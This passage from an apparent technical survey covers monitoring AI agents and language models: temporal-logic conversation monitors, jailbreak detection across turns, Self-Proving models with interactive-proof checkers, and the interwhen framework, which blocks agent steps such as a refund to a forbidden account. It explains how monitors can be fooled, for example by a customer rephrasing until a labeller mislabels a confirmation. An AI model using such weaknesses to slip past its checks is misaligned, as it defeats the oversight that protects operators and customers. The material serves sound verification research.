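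None of the three benchmarks records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time windows. One rule allows a data export only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12 and flags one at hour 48. After a new consent at hour 50, it accepts an export at hour 60. These tests show that the logic can express such rules, but they don't measure how often real agents break them.

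### When a model supplies the propositions

In a conversation, the relevant propositions may be "the customer has agreed to a fee" or "the assistant has promised a delivery date", and no simple program can reliably test whether they are true.

TemporalGuard, a framework by Cohen and colleagues, applies temporal-logic monitors to conversations and is discussed in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026). A language model decides which propositions each message makes true, and the monitor then updates its bits as in the refund example. The monitor's verdict is correct by construction for the propositions it receives, but the model can get those propositions wrong.

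Temporal operators can compound these errors. Once the bit for "once confirmed" is set, it stays set, so a single false confirmation lets every later refund in the conversation pass. By contrast, a mistake about whether the current reply promises a refund affects only that turn. Suppose the model wrongly labels 1% of messages as confirmations, independently each time. After 50 messages, the probability that the bit is wrongly set is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a dishonest customer can keep rephrasing a message until the model labels it as a confirmation.

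*SpecGuard* (2026) uses temporal rules to detect jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) that extend over several messages. Its propositions describe the user's current message, the model's reply and the history of the dialogue, for example whether a goal from an earlier turn is still active. Each rule describes a forbidden pattern, and the monitor raises an alarm when the conversation completes that pattern. The alarm lists the turns and propositions that matched, so a person can check whether the propositions were labelled correctly.

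Shashank also holds that a verdict on text can't guarantee more than the labels support, and has two labellers work separately to expose their disagreements. This won't reveal mistakes that both make.

Language models can also write the rules. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) had a model translate English requirements into past-time LTL and then write the monitor, prompting it to check its own output. The model can make errors at each stage, and the English is often ambiguous. "Every request is followed by an answer" could mean in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Unlike a wrong label, a wrong formula affects every conversation, but people can read and test the formula before using the monitor.

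The shop can protect against wrong labels more simply by letting only the identity tool's output set the confirmation bit. It can then use the model only for propositions about the current reply, where a mistake lasts for one turn.

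## Self-Proving models and checkers weaker than the generator

A monitor can use temporal rules to check the order of events, but not whether an answer is correct, and it usually has no correct answer to compare it with. For some tasks, though, a checker with very little computing power can verify an answer it could not have found, if the generator also supplies a proof.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose a generator outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The checker first confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159 (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53). It then computes 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

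The two checks catch different mistakes. A claim of 51 fails the division test. A claim of 1 passes that test but fails the second check, which requires whole numbers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1. This is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 53.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to write proofs of this kind. Their checker does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, regardless of how the generator found its numbers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, and the proof is −11 and 13. These numbers are harder to guess, but checking them takes the same five operations.

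A checker could find greatest common divisors itself, since Euclid's algorithm is fast. The gap between finding an answer and checking it is much wider for factoring. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find them from their product in a practical amount of time. If a generator did find the two factors, a checker would only need to multiply them to confirm the answer.

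### Freivalds' random test

Some checks use random numbers and need no proof from the generator. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks a claimed product AB = C without computing AB. The checker picks a random column r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, using at most 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is at most 3 million per round, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

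Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the generator outputs a matrix C with the rows (4, 5) and (10, 8). With r = (1, 1), the checker gets (8, 18) for A(Br) and (9, 18) for Cr, so it rejects C. With r = (1, 0), it gets (4, 10) for both and accepts the wrong product. The mistake is in the second column, so the test finds it only when the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

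The same argument works for any wrong product. Let D = AB − C, and let dᵢⱼ be a nonzero entry of D. If every entry of r except rⱼ is fixed, the i-th entry of Dr is a fixed number plus dᵢⱼrⱼ, which cannot be zero for both rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1. So at least half of all columns r expose the mistake. A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

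This probability depends only on the checker's coin tosses, so it is the same even if an adversary chose the matrices. But the checker must draw r after it receives C. If the generator had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any values in the second column of C without being detected.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the checker can also ask questions. For example, a taster might claim that two wines taste different, while the host can't tell them apart. The host pours one at random, out of sight, and asks which it is. The taster can answer correctly every time if the wines differ, but can only guess if they are identical, and then has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of getting through twenty rounds. Repeated correct answers can therefore convince the host that the wines differ, even though the host can't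 taste the difference.

The theory calls the generator the prover, P, and the checker the verifier, V. Let F\*(x) be the correct answer to the input x. V receives x and a claimed answer y, puts questions to P over a fixed number of rounds, and accepts or rejects. In the version that Amit and colleagues use, V is a program with access to random numbers whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. It must satisfy two conditions:

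- Completeness: there is an honest prover P\* such that, for every x, V accepts F\*(x) with probability 1 after questioning P\*.
- Soundness: for every prover P, every x and every y ≠ F\*(x), V accepts y with probability at most s.

The soundness error s is an upper bound on the probability that the verifier V accepts a wrong answer. It is 0 when V checks a greatest common divisor and 2⁻²⁰ when V runs twenty rounds of Freivalds' test. V should also need less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could compute the answer itself.

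Soundness holds for every input and every prover, including a model that has read the checker's code, a model whose training rewarded deception, and a prover with unlimited computing power. A trained checker's measured error rate is not guaranteed to hold across all inputs and provers.

Completeness guarantees that some prover can justify every correct answer to the checker, but the generator may not be able to. Suppose the generator correctly outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, but gives the coefficients 2 and −2 as its proof. The checker rejects the correct answer because 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 is 106.

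A monitor can also use these checks in the middle of a trace by requiring a proof for every claim of a certain kind as soon as the generator writes it, though the steps between those claims remain unchecked. If a trace contains fifty matrix products and the monitor tests each with twenty fresh rounds, the probability that any wrong one passes is at most 50 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.005%.

### What a Self-Proving model promises

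Amit and colleagues call a model Self-Proving if it usually gives an answer and then convinces a fixed checker of it. They choose a probability distribution μ over inputs and define the model's verifiability as

ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x comes from μ and y is the model's answer to x. A model is β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β.

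High verifiability implies high accuracy. A β-Self-Proving model gets V to accept with probability at least β, and V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

The number β is an average over μ. A model that proves 96% of its answers for numbers up to 10,000 may prove far fewer for longer numbers, and β gives no information about any particular question. Soundness doesn't depend on μ, so if the inputs change, the checker may reject more answers, but the bound on its chance of accepting a wrong answer stays the same.

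This is useful only if s is small, because s limits the chance that a wrong answer passes, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a generator gets only 10 of 100 matrix products right and the checker runs one round of Freivalds' test, the checker accepts the 10 correct products and perhaps 45 of the 90 wrong ones. Most accepted products are then wrong, even though the bound s = 1/2 holds. With twenty rounds, the expected number of wrong products accepted falls below 0.0001.

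Retries can also raise the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer fails the check should generate another one or find a better model. Each wrong attempt has a new chance of at most s to pass, so the total risk over k attempts can grow to k × s. For a thousand attempts at s = 2⁻²⁰ this is about 0.1%, and for the greatest common divisor, where s = 0, it stays at zero.

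### Training on accepted proofs

Language models normally learn by gradient methods, which compute how a small change in each parameter would affect a score and then adjust the parameters to improve it. A checker is an ordinary program that returns accept or reject, and it can't be differentiated. Amit and colleagues give two training methods that avoid this problem.

The first, Transcript Learning, requires accepted conversations between the checker and a prover. The model learns to reproduce the prover's answer and replies, with the checker's questions serving only as context. Each update follows, on average, the gradient of the agreement A(θ), the probability that the model's side of the conversation matches the recorded one exactly. Because the checker accepted every recorded conversation, A(θ) is a lower bound on ver(θ), and increasing A(θ) raises that bound.

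A model can convince the checker much more often than it matches the recorded proof, because a claim may have many proofs. In a proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the coefficients −2 and 3 work as well as 1 and −1, since −424 + 477 = 53 and 212 − 159 = 53. If the recorded proof uses 1 and −1, a model that writes −2 and 3 convinces the checker but doesn't match the record.

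The accepted conversations can come from running an honest prover, if a fast enough one exists. Otherwise, it may be possible to start from the proof and construct a matching question. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where a user needs a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. But the training questions then reflect how they were constructed, and the model may learn this pattern instead of the task.

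The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs no recorded proofs. The model answers a question and tries to prove its answer, and the learning program runs the checker. The update makes the whole attempt more likely if the checker accepts it, and otherwise leaves the parameters unchanged. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability, so training rewards any valid proof. But a model that never produces an accepted proof learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues propose Transcript Learning as a first stage.

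They prove a convergence theorem for Transcript Learning only. Let C be the largest number of tokens in a proof conversation, B a bound on the size of the parameter vector, and L a bound on how strongly the log-probability of a token reacts to the parameters. Assume that some parameters within the bound B reach an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. Assume also that A(θ) is concave, which means roughly that it has the shape of a single hill, without lower peaks where the training could get stuck. Then training on

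N ≥ 4C²B²L²/ε²

conversations yields a model whose expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε. The proof applies a standard result on gradient ascent, by which the remaining distance from the best agreement is at most CBL/√N, here ε/2. Proofs half as long need a quarter of the training conversations, and halving ε takes four times as many.

Concavity does not hold in general for neural networks, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real model will learn to prove its answers. The agreement assumption is also hard to meet when the recorded proofs vary, because no model can match a randomly chosen proof nearly every time. The checker's soundness depends on neither assumption, so if training fails, the user gets many rejections but wrong answers still don't pass.

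### The experiment with greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues trained a model from scratch with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The inputs were pairs of numbers up to 10,000, sampled with a bias toward small numbers. They tested the model on 1,000 pairs it had not seen in training.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not trained to prove |
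| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model answered correctly far more often than it produced a proof the checker accepted. Because s = 0, every accepted answer was correct, so the checker rejected a correct answer for roughly 38% of the pairs.

RLVF worked, but very slowly. Its single run took four million iterations, and over a month on one graphics processor, to reach a verifiability of about 78%. The run started from a weaker model than the one in the second row. The paper gives that starting model's verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

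The best results came from the annotated version, in which the model wrote out some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm before giving its proof. For 46 and 39, these steps begin with the remainders 7 and 4. A program then removed the steps and passed only the final numbers to the checker. Models trained on more steps proved more answers. They also proved answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm can solve in the number of steps they wrote out, so they had learned to do more than write out the algorithm's steps.

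The checker never reads these intermediate steps, so an error in them does no harm if the final numbers pass, and a passing proof is no evidence that the steps before it were valid. The guarantee covers only the answer, whereas a step checker can correctly approve every step and still miss a wrong final answer.

For a user, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows. The ordinary model makes about 2 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and the user can't tell which ones they are. The annotated model makes about 14, but the checker rejects all of them, along with about 26 correct answers. The other 960 are certain to be correct. The annotated model is the better choice, despite being less accurate, when mistakes are serious and the user has another way to handle the 40 rejected questions.

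This experiment is small, and a few lines of ordinary code solve its task perfectly. Each new task would need its own trained model. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to write proofs for a fixed checker, but it gives little indication of how often a large model would succeed on a hard problem.

Amit and colleagues published this work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, by then a common technique for training reasoning models, as an implementation of their second training method, RLVF, with an added penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The training method carries over more easily than the guarantee, because a reward program that compares final answers with stored solutions can train a model but can't check answers to new questions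 that have no stored solution.

### Checking a claimed average

A user may also want to verify an owner's claim that a model proves 96% of its answers. Measuring a rate to within a margin g takes on the order of 1/g² test cases, or 2,500 for a margin of two percentage points. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the owner can do most of this work.

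In the simplest version, the auditor draws all the test inputs and the owner reports the result for each. The auditor checks that the reported results average to the claimed rate, then re-evaluates a random sample on the order of 1/g inputs (50 in the example). To shift the average by g, the owner must misreport at least a share g of the results, and a sample a few times larger than 1/g will very probably include at least one misreported result.

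The method covers any yes-or-no score, including accuracy and harmlessness. When human raters supply the scores, the owner's raters and the auditor's may disagree, and the protocol then works only if the margin exceeds twice their average disagreement. An average disagreement of 3 points, for example, requires a margin above 6 points. The result is still an average over the auditor's source of inputs, and it holds only if the owner doesn't change the model during the audit.

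### Which tasks have such checkers

A task has a checker of this kind if someone can define the correct answers exactly and design a proof that takes less computation to check than to find. Examples include factoring, solving equations, and planning a timetable under fixed constraints. Formal mathematics also qualifies because proof assistants such as Lean accept only complete proofs. A system called Safe uses Lean to check reasoning steps translated into logic.

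Interaction greatly extends the range of problems whose answers a checker can verify. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. One such problem is whether the player to move can force a win in a given position of the board game Hex. But the theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which a language model doesn't have.

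The difference matters when a delivery company asks for a route through forty towns. If the generator claims that its route is shorter than 900 kilometres, the checker can verify this by adding up the distances. If the generator claims that no shorter route exists, an interactive proof is possible in principle, but nobody knows how to compute the prover's answers efficiently for such problems in general.

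Researchers therefore look for doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover's work is also limited. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) constructs them for problems that a machine can decide using polynomial memory and n^O(log n) time, where n is the input length. This time limit grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The prover's work is polynomial in the time needed to solve the problem directly, and the checker's is polynomial in n.

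Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to cases where an approximate answer is enough, by adding a measure of error and a tolerance. Their example is counting the primes below a given number. The checker must accept exact answers from an honest prover and reject answers outside the tolerance, but it may accept or reject inexact answers within the tolerance.

Many of the tasks people give language models have no such definition of correctness, so a soundness theorem has no F\*(x) to refer to. For example, whether a summary is fair, or whether a reply to an angry customer strikes the right tone, depends on judgement. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that Self-Proving models rely on hand-written checkers. It instead studies trained checkers, which apply to more tasks. Learning a checker from labelled examples also widens the range of tasks, but it requires assumptions about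 the data.

Even a perfect checker verifies an answer only for the input it receives. If the model misreads 221 as 212, the checker certifies 53 as the answer for the wrong pair of numbers.

Safety filters have a harder task than the checkers in interactive proofs, because prompts don't come with proofs that they are harmless. A checker can be weak because it may reject any answer that lacks a convincing proof, but an input filter that did the same would turn away almost every honest user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are some language models for which no input filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful input.

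## interwhen and code checks on an unfinished trace

Bhat and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed interwhen with partners at three universities. It works with an ordinary reasoning model and reads the trace while the model is still writing it, whereas a Self-Proving model needs special training and its checker reads only the answer and the proof. Most of interwhen's checkers are small programs that test values found in the trace, such as the target of a refund or a position in a maze. Unlike VeriCoT and Safe, which translate each step into logic, these programs don't test whether one sentence follows from another.

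Earlier methods for checking partial solutions usually impose the steps from outside. Tree of Thoughts, for example, has the model propose several next steps, scores them and continues from the best ones. Bhat and colleagues wanted the model to choose its own approach in a single trace, with the monitor interrupting only after an error. Their results suggest that imposing steps from outside can greatly reduce accuracy. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, the open model Qwen3-30B solved 95.5% by itself but only 17.2% under Tree of Thoughts, which also used more than eight times as many tokens. With interwhen, it solved 98.5% and used 9% more tokens than by itself.

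### A refund to the wrong account

Suppose the customer with order 4417 paid by card but wants the 60 euros on a PayPal account. The retail policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, permits refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. As a function of the partial trace, this rule returns:

- unknown, if the trace contains no refund call yet or doesn't show the original payment method;
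- true, if the refund goes to the original payment method or to one of the customer's gift cards;
- false, if it goes anywhere else.

The agent looks up the order, and the tool's output names the card. The agent then writes a refund call with the PayPal account as the target. interwhen processes the call as follows:

1. The software recognises the tool call as the end of a step. In free reasoning, where steps have no such clear boundary, it polls the trace after a set number of line breaks.
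2. It extracts the state, here the refund's target and the original payment method.
3. It looks up which checkers apply to this state. A refund call activates the payment rule but not, for example, a rule about address changes.
4. It runs those checkers in parallel with the generator.
5. The payment checker returns false. The software stops the generator, deletes any text after the checked step, adds a message that refunds to PayPal are not allowed for this order, and lets the model continue.
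6. If the model proposes another forbidden target, the same thing happens again. After five retries, the next failed check ends the run without an answer.

Running the checkers in parallel saves time because the generator doesn't have to wait for checks that pass. It is safe only for steps that the software can undo. Deleting text doesn't reverse a payment, for example, so interwhen holds any tool call that changes data until its checks are complete. Amit Sharma, one of the developers, says in a talk on Bhat and colleagues' project page that parallel checking is for reversible tool calls.

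In the published algorithm, the rollback returns the trace to the boundary where the software extracted the state, so the rejected step stays in the text and the feedback follows it. This is harmless for a tool call, because the call never ran. But when the steps are written reasoning, the returned trace may still contain wrong steps that the model later corrected, so a reader can't assume that every line passed the checks.

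The algorithm also keeps a single retry counter for the whole run, so an agent that makes six unrelated mistakes in a long task returns no answer, even if it corrected each of the first five immediately.

Feedback inserted in the middle of the model's reasoning is written in the first person. In maze tasks it can begin with "Wait, I made an error", like the self-corrections that reasoning models often write. To measure its effect, Bhat and colleagues replayed saved traces with and without each feedback message and compared the probability that the model would choose the correct answer from four options. Feedback raised this probability by 33 percentage points on average in mazes, but by only 8 points on SpatialMap, a set of questions about the relative positions of places. The first message in a maze trace had the largest effect, raising the probability from 40% to 88%. Later messages added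 less, and the probability before them was already higher.

### State extraction by forking

The payment checker can read its values from the named fields of tool calls and tool outputs. Reasoning about a maze has no such fields, so a parser would have to find the moves among guesses and corrections and work out which ones the model has since dropped.

interwhen avoids this problem by forking. The software copies the trace so far, appends the beginning of a form, and has the same model fill it in. For a maze, the form has spaces for the start, the exit and each move, with coordinates, direction and a running count of turns. The copy writes about 300 tokens. In the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, the appended text is the start of a sentence about the expression found so far, and about 20 tokens are enough. The original trace continues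 without the form. An earlier version of interwhen instead prompted the model to write its whole trace in a fixed format, which also changed how it worked when nothing was wrong.

A program then checks the completed form. The maze checker simulates the moves on the grid and looks for moves into walls and wrongly labelled turns. For ZebraLogic and SpatialMap, the solver Z3 tests whether the claims contradict the clues.

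The checker tests what the copy wrote, which may differ from what the main trace goes on to write. Bhat and colleagues encountered this on VERINA, a benchmark for writing programs and specifications in Lean, where a copy's program could compile even though the main trace's final answer did not. They now end the reasoning once a copy's program compiles and have the model give its final answer.

SpatialMap carries another risk. The software writes the relations given in the problem into the copy, so that the copy can go straight to its own conclusions. If the main trace has misread one of those relations, the copy may not reproduce the mistake, because its text contains the correct version.

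Agents sometimes need values that only the customer can supply, such as a phone number or whether they are travelling. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads these from the customer's message. Replacing it with the much larger GPT-5.4 changed the telecom results by at most 0.4 percentage points. Bhat and colleagues compared extracted values with the true ones for all three sources:

| Source of the values | Samples | Wrong | Missing |
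|---|---|---|---|
| Maze reasoning, through a fork | about 12,000 | 5 (0.04%) | 15 |
| Tool calls, through a parser | 14,587 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer messages, through a small model | 398 | 0 | 0 |

The result for tool calls is unsurprising, since no language model is involved. The result for customer messages is weaker evidence, because with no errors in 398 samples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. The maze figure is per state, and a trace contains many states. If errors are independent, a trace with twenty extracted states has about a 0.8% chance of containing a wrong one.

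### Checkers written from a policy document

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so interwhen uses a large language model to turn each rule into code once, before the agent starts work. For each rule, the model writes a specification in Lean, an executable checker, and a proof that the checker agrees with the specification on all inputs. If the code doesn't compile or the proof fails, the model tries again.

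For the refund rule, let t be the refund's target, o the original payment method and G the list of the customer's gift cards. A simplified version of the three parts is:

- Specification: ValidMethod(t, o, G) holds if t = o or t ∈ G.
- Checker: validMethodBool(t, o, G) compares t with o and, if they differ, searches G for t.
- Theorem: for all t, o and G, the checker returns true exactly when ValidMethod(t, o, G) holds.

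Here the specification and the checker are so similar that the proof adds little. A proof is more useful for the telecom policy's rule that a customer may have only one bill awaiting payment at a time. A natural specification is that any two bills awaiting payment are the same bill. A checker might instead count the bills in a list that have that status. If the list can contain the same bill twice, the count can reach two when only one bill is open, so the checker disagrees with the specification and no proof exists. The failed proof would reveal a false rejection that ordinary tests could easily miss.

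People still have to compare each specification with its sentence in the policy. Bhat and colleagues did this for all 20 rules of the telecom policy and found no mismatches. Generating the telecom checkers cost about $2 in tokens, and they run without a large model.

The same language model writes the table that determines which checkers apply to which state, but the proof does not cover this table. If the table omits the payment rule for a tool that issues store credit, the payment checker never runs on that tool, even if its proof is sound. A reviewer would have to read the table as well.

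The agent got its best telecom result, 87.70%, with Python checkers that people had validated by hand. It scored 83.77% with the automatically generated and proved Lean checkers. Bhat and colleagues call the two results comparable. The difference is four or five of the 114 tasks, and they give no error bars, so it could be chance.

Some of interwhen's checkers can't be reviewed this way. In one set-up for a safety benchmark, a language model writes new rules for every request, so nobody can compare them with a policy before the agent acts. For VitaBench, a set of travel-booking tasks, a language model extracts the customer's wishes, and a model with a separate prompt judges whether each booking violates them.

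### From "100% soundness" to a narrower claim

In the first version, Bhat and colleagues claimed "100% soundness", by which they meant that any answer the system returns is correct. They made this claim for mazes, where the system answered 98.7% of tasks correctly, and for SpatialMap, where it answered 86.1% correctly. If the claim was true, the system returned no answer on the remaining tasks.

The SpatialMap method could not support such a strong claim. A small language model translated the generator's statements into solver input, and a mistranslation could let a false statement pass. The solver also tested only for contradictions. If a library and a park both lie north of a school, the statement that the park lies north of the library contradicts neither fact, but it may still be false.

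In an abstract for the ICLR conference, Bhat and colleagues narrow the claim to "100% soundness with respect to full verifier", which means agreement with the checkers rather than correctness. In the latest version, they write that returned answers satisfy all checks "modulo any LLM-based variable extraction errors". This is more accurate because the guarantee depends on the LLM extracting the variables correctly.

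How much the claim guarantees then depends on what the checks test. In the Game of 24, the checker verifies that the expression uses each number exactly once and equals 24, so an answer that passes is correct. On VERINA, the checker only compiles the program, which guarantees little because a program that compiles can still compute the wrong result. Compiler errors are still useful feedback, and Qwen3-30B's success rate in writing VERINA programs rose from 56.1% to 71.6% with interwhen.

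The exception for extraction errors must also include missing values, because an unknown verdict doesn't stop the run.

The guarantee is strongest when the values come from tool calls and the software waits for the verdict before letting a call take effect. As in AGENT-C, no trained model then operates between the call and the verdict. But unlike AGENT-C, interwhen's checkers test only the trace so far and don't search for a compliant continuation, so an agent can pass every check and still reach a point where none exists.

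### A two-state model of steering

Soundness concerns the answers the system returns. It doesn't establish whether interrupting the model makes it more compliant, since feedback can also confuse a model that was doing well. Bhat and colleagues analyse this with a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The two states are compliant and non-compliant, and the trace starts out compliant.

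Without a monitor, a compliant trace becomes non-compliant at the next step with probability δ (drift), and a non-compliant trace becomes compliant again with probability γ (self-recovery). If qₜ is the probability of compliance at step t, then

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)qₜ + γ(1 − qₜ).

In the long run, qₜ approaches γ/(γ + δ), the value at which it stops changing. With a drift of 0.05 and a self-recovery of 0.02, this is 0.02/0.07, or about 0.286.

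The monitor adds four probabilities:

- β: the monitor flags a non-compliant trace.
- β′: the monitor leaves a compliant trace alone.
- φ_fix: after feedback on a real violation, the trace is compliant at the next step.
- φ_safe: after a false alarm, a compliant trace stays compliant.

When the monitor doesn't intervene, the trace follows the old probabilities. A steered trace therefore stays compliant with probability a and recovers with probability b, where

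a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ.

Its long-run compliance is b/(1 − a + b). Theorem 4.1 gives the condition under which this is at least as high as without the monitor:

γ/δ ≤ b/(1 − a).

Each side is the probability of recovering compliance divided by the probability of losing it. If this ratio is r, long-run compliance is r/(1 + r), so the larger ratio gives higher long-run compliance.

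The following table compares good and poor feedback for the same underlying model:

| | No monitor | Good feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| β′ | – | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| φ_safe | – | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| β | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| φ_fix | – | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability of staying compliant | 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.86 |
| Probability of recovering | 0.02 | 0.542 | 0.047 |
| Ratio of recovery to loss | 0.4 | 10.6 | 0.34 |
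| Compliance after ten steps | 0.631 | 0.914 | 0.346 |
| Long-run compliance | 0.286 | 0.914 | 0.251 |

Both monitors detect 90% of violations, so the difference between them comes from false alarms and the effect of the feedback. Poor feedback more than doubles the probability of recovery, but it also raises the probability of losing compliance from 0.05 to 0.14. The resulting loss is only 3.5 percentage points in the long run, but more than 28 after ten steps, which is about as long as many agent tasks last.

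Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which steering does not reduce compliance at any step. It assumes that 1 − δ ≥ γ, so a compliant trace is at least as likely to be compliant at the next step as a non-compliant one. It also assumes that φ_fix ≥ γ, so feedback on a real violation works at least as well as no feedback. Finally, it assumes that either the monitor never raises a false alarm (β′ = 1) or false alarms don't make a compliant trace less likely to stay compliant (φ_safe ≥ 1 − δ). Under these assumptions, a ≥ 1 − δ and b ≥ γ, and the result follows by induction over the steps.

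The good feedback in the table doesn't meet the last assumption, because its φ_safe of 0.9 is below 0.95. After one step, the steered trace is slightly less likely to be compliant than the unsteered one (0.949 compared with 0.95). From the second step on, it is more likely to be compliant (0.928 compared with 0.904 at the second step). Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder wording, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate", so that the model doesn't abandon a correct step.

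The main text and the appendix of the paper define compliance differently. In the main text, a trace is compliant if no checker has returned false. Under this definition, a violation the checkers miss doesn't count, and a false alarm makes the trace non-compliant, so β and β′ are both 1 by definition and the theorems can't describe an imperfect monitor. The appendix defines compliance by the rules themselves and treats the checkers' verdict as a separate event that may be wrong. The theorems need this definition, although it still covers only the rules in the policy.

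For safety properties, self-recovery (γ) is zero, because later steps can't undo a violation. The unmonitored model's long-run compliance is then also zero, so any monitor, however poor, meets the condition of Theorem 4.1. The poor feedback from the table would meet it too, even though after ten steps it would have lowered compliance from about 60% to 34%. Theorem 4.2 gives a more useful test here, and the poor feedback fails it.

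The analysis also leaves out the retry limit, which ends a run at the sixth alarm. With the good feedback in the table, the monitor raises an alarm at about one step in ten in the long run, so the sixth alarm would come after roughly sixty steps on average. The long-run values therefore describe runs that the actual software would already have stopped.

Bhat and colleagues fitted the model to two telecom rules whose compliance they could check from the logs alone. They estimated a drift of 0.45, no self-recovery, perfect detection, no false alarms and a successful repair after every piece of feedback. Measured compliance rose from 0.62 to 1.00, while the model's long-run values are 0 and about 0.69. They note that finite runs need not match long-run values and consider only the direction of the change confirmed.

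With these estimates, however, the chain can't produce a compliance of 1.00 at any later step. It gives 0.55 after one step and about 0.75 after two, then settles near 0.69. This is probably because the chain records each violation and repairs it one step later, whereas the real software can stop a forbidden call before it takes effect. The chain understates the benefit of monitoring for such calls.

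### Where the improvement came from

In the main telecom test, the agent had to complete 114 support tasks in "solo" mode, without a customer to talk to. Bhat and colleagues combined three groups of checkers. The first comes from the written policy, and the second from rules they added after inspecting the model's traces on ten training tasks. The third is a completeness checker, which lists the actions the request requires and tests whether the agent has performed them all before the session ends.

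| Checkers | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.17% | 100% |
| Completeness only | 38.67% | 112% |
| Written policy only | 42.11% | 117% |
| Policy and added rules | 71.10% | 97% |
| Policy, added rules and completeness | 87.70% | 97% |

The written policy alone accounts for about 10 of the 55.5 points gained, and the added rules account for another 29. The completeness checker adds 6.5 points by itself and 16.6 when combined with the others. It runs when the agent tries to finish, which lets it enforce what would otherwise be a liveness property.

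The feedback can also suggest which tool to call next, so part of the improvement may come from this advice rather than from blocking violations. When a simulated customer took part, the score rose from 24.56% to 41.20% with policy checkers and to 55.26% with all three groups. The total gain was smaller than in solo mode, but the gain from policy checkers alone was larger.

Bhat and colleagues tested whether checking unfinished traces helps by applying the same checkers to final answers only, with up to four attempts. Accuracy on mazes was 88.8%, compared with 97.9% when the checkers also ran during the reasoning. The final answer to a maze problem is just the letter of an option, while the intermediate steps contain moves that a program can simulate. In the Game of 24, both methods reached 99.5%, because the intermediate check tests the same thing as the final one. Checking early still used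 about a third fewer tokens, because the software ended the reasoning when it found a correct expression.

Feedback helps only if the model can act on it. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, the small model Gemma-4-E4B solved 23.4% without interwhen and 29.2% with it. Generating four complete solutions and having a language model pick the best reached 43.8%, but used four times as many tokens. On the same puzzles, interwhen raised Qwen3-30B from 79.2% to 92.2% with only 3% more tokens. Independent attempts may therefore work better than feedback for a weak model when there is plenty of computing time.

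### Vague and incomplete policies

AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid harmful actions, depends on instructions such as "do not ignore implicit or potential risks". A program can't test these directly the way it can compare two payment methods. Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn them into rules that block certain tools or require one tool call before another. The model's prompt included warning signs to look for in the tools' descriptions, such as a missing permission check or an irreversible effect.

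| Rules | Safe behavior | Helpfulness on tasks the agent can do safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.75% | 98.24% |
| General rules for each environment | 58.34% | 95.38% |
| General rules and rules for each request | 72.31% | 89.26% |

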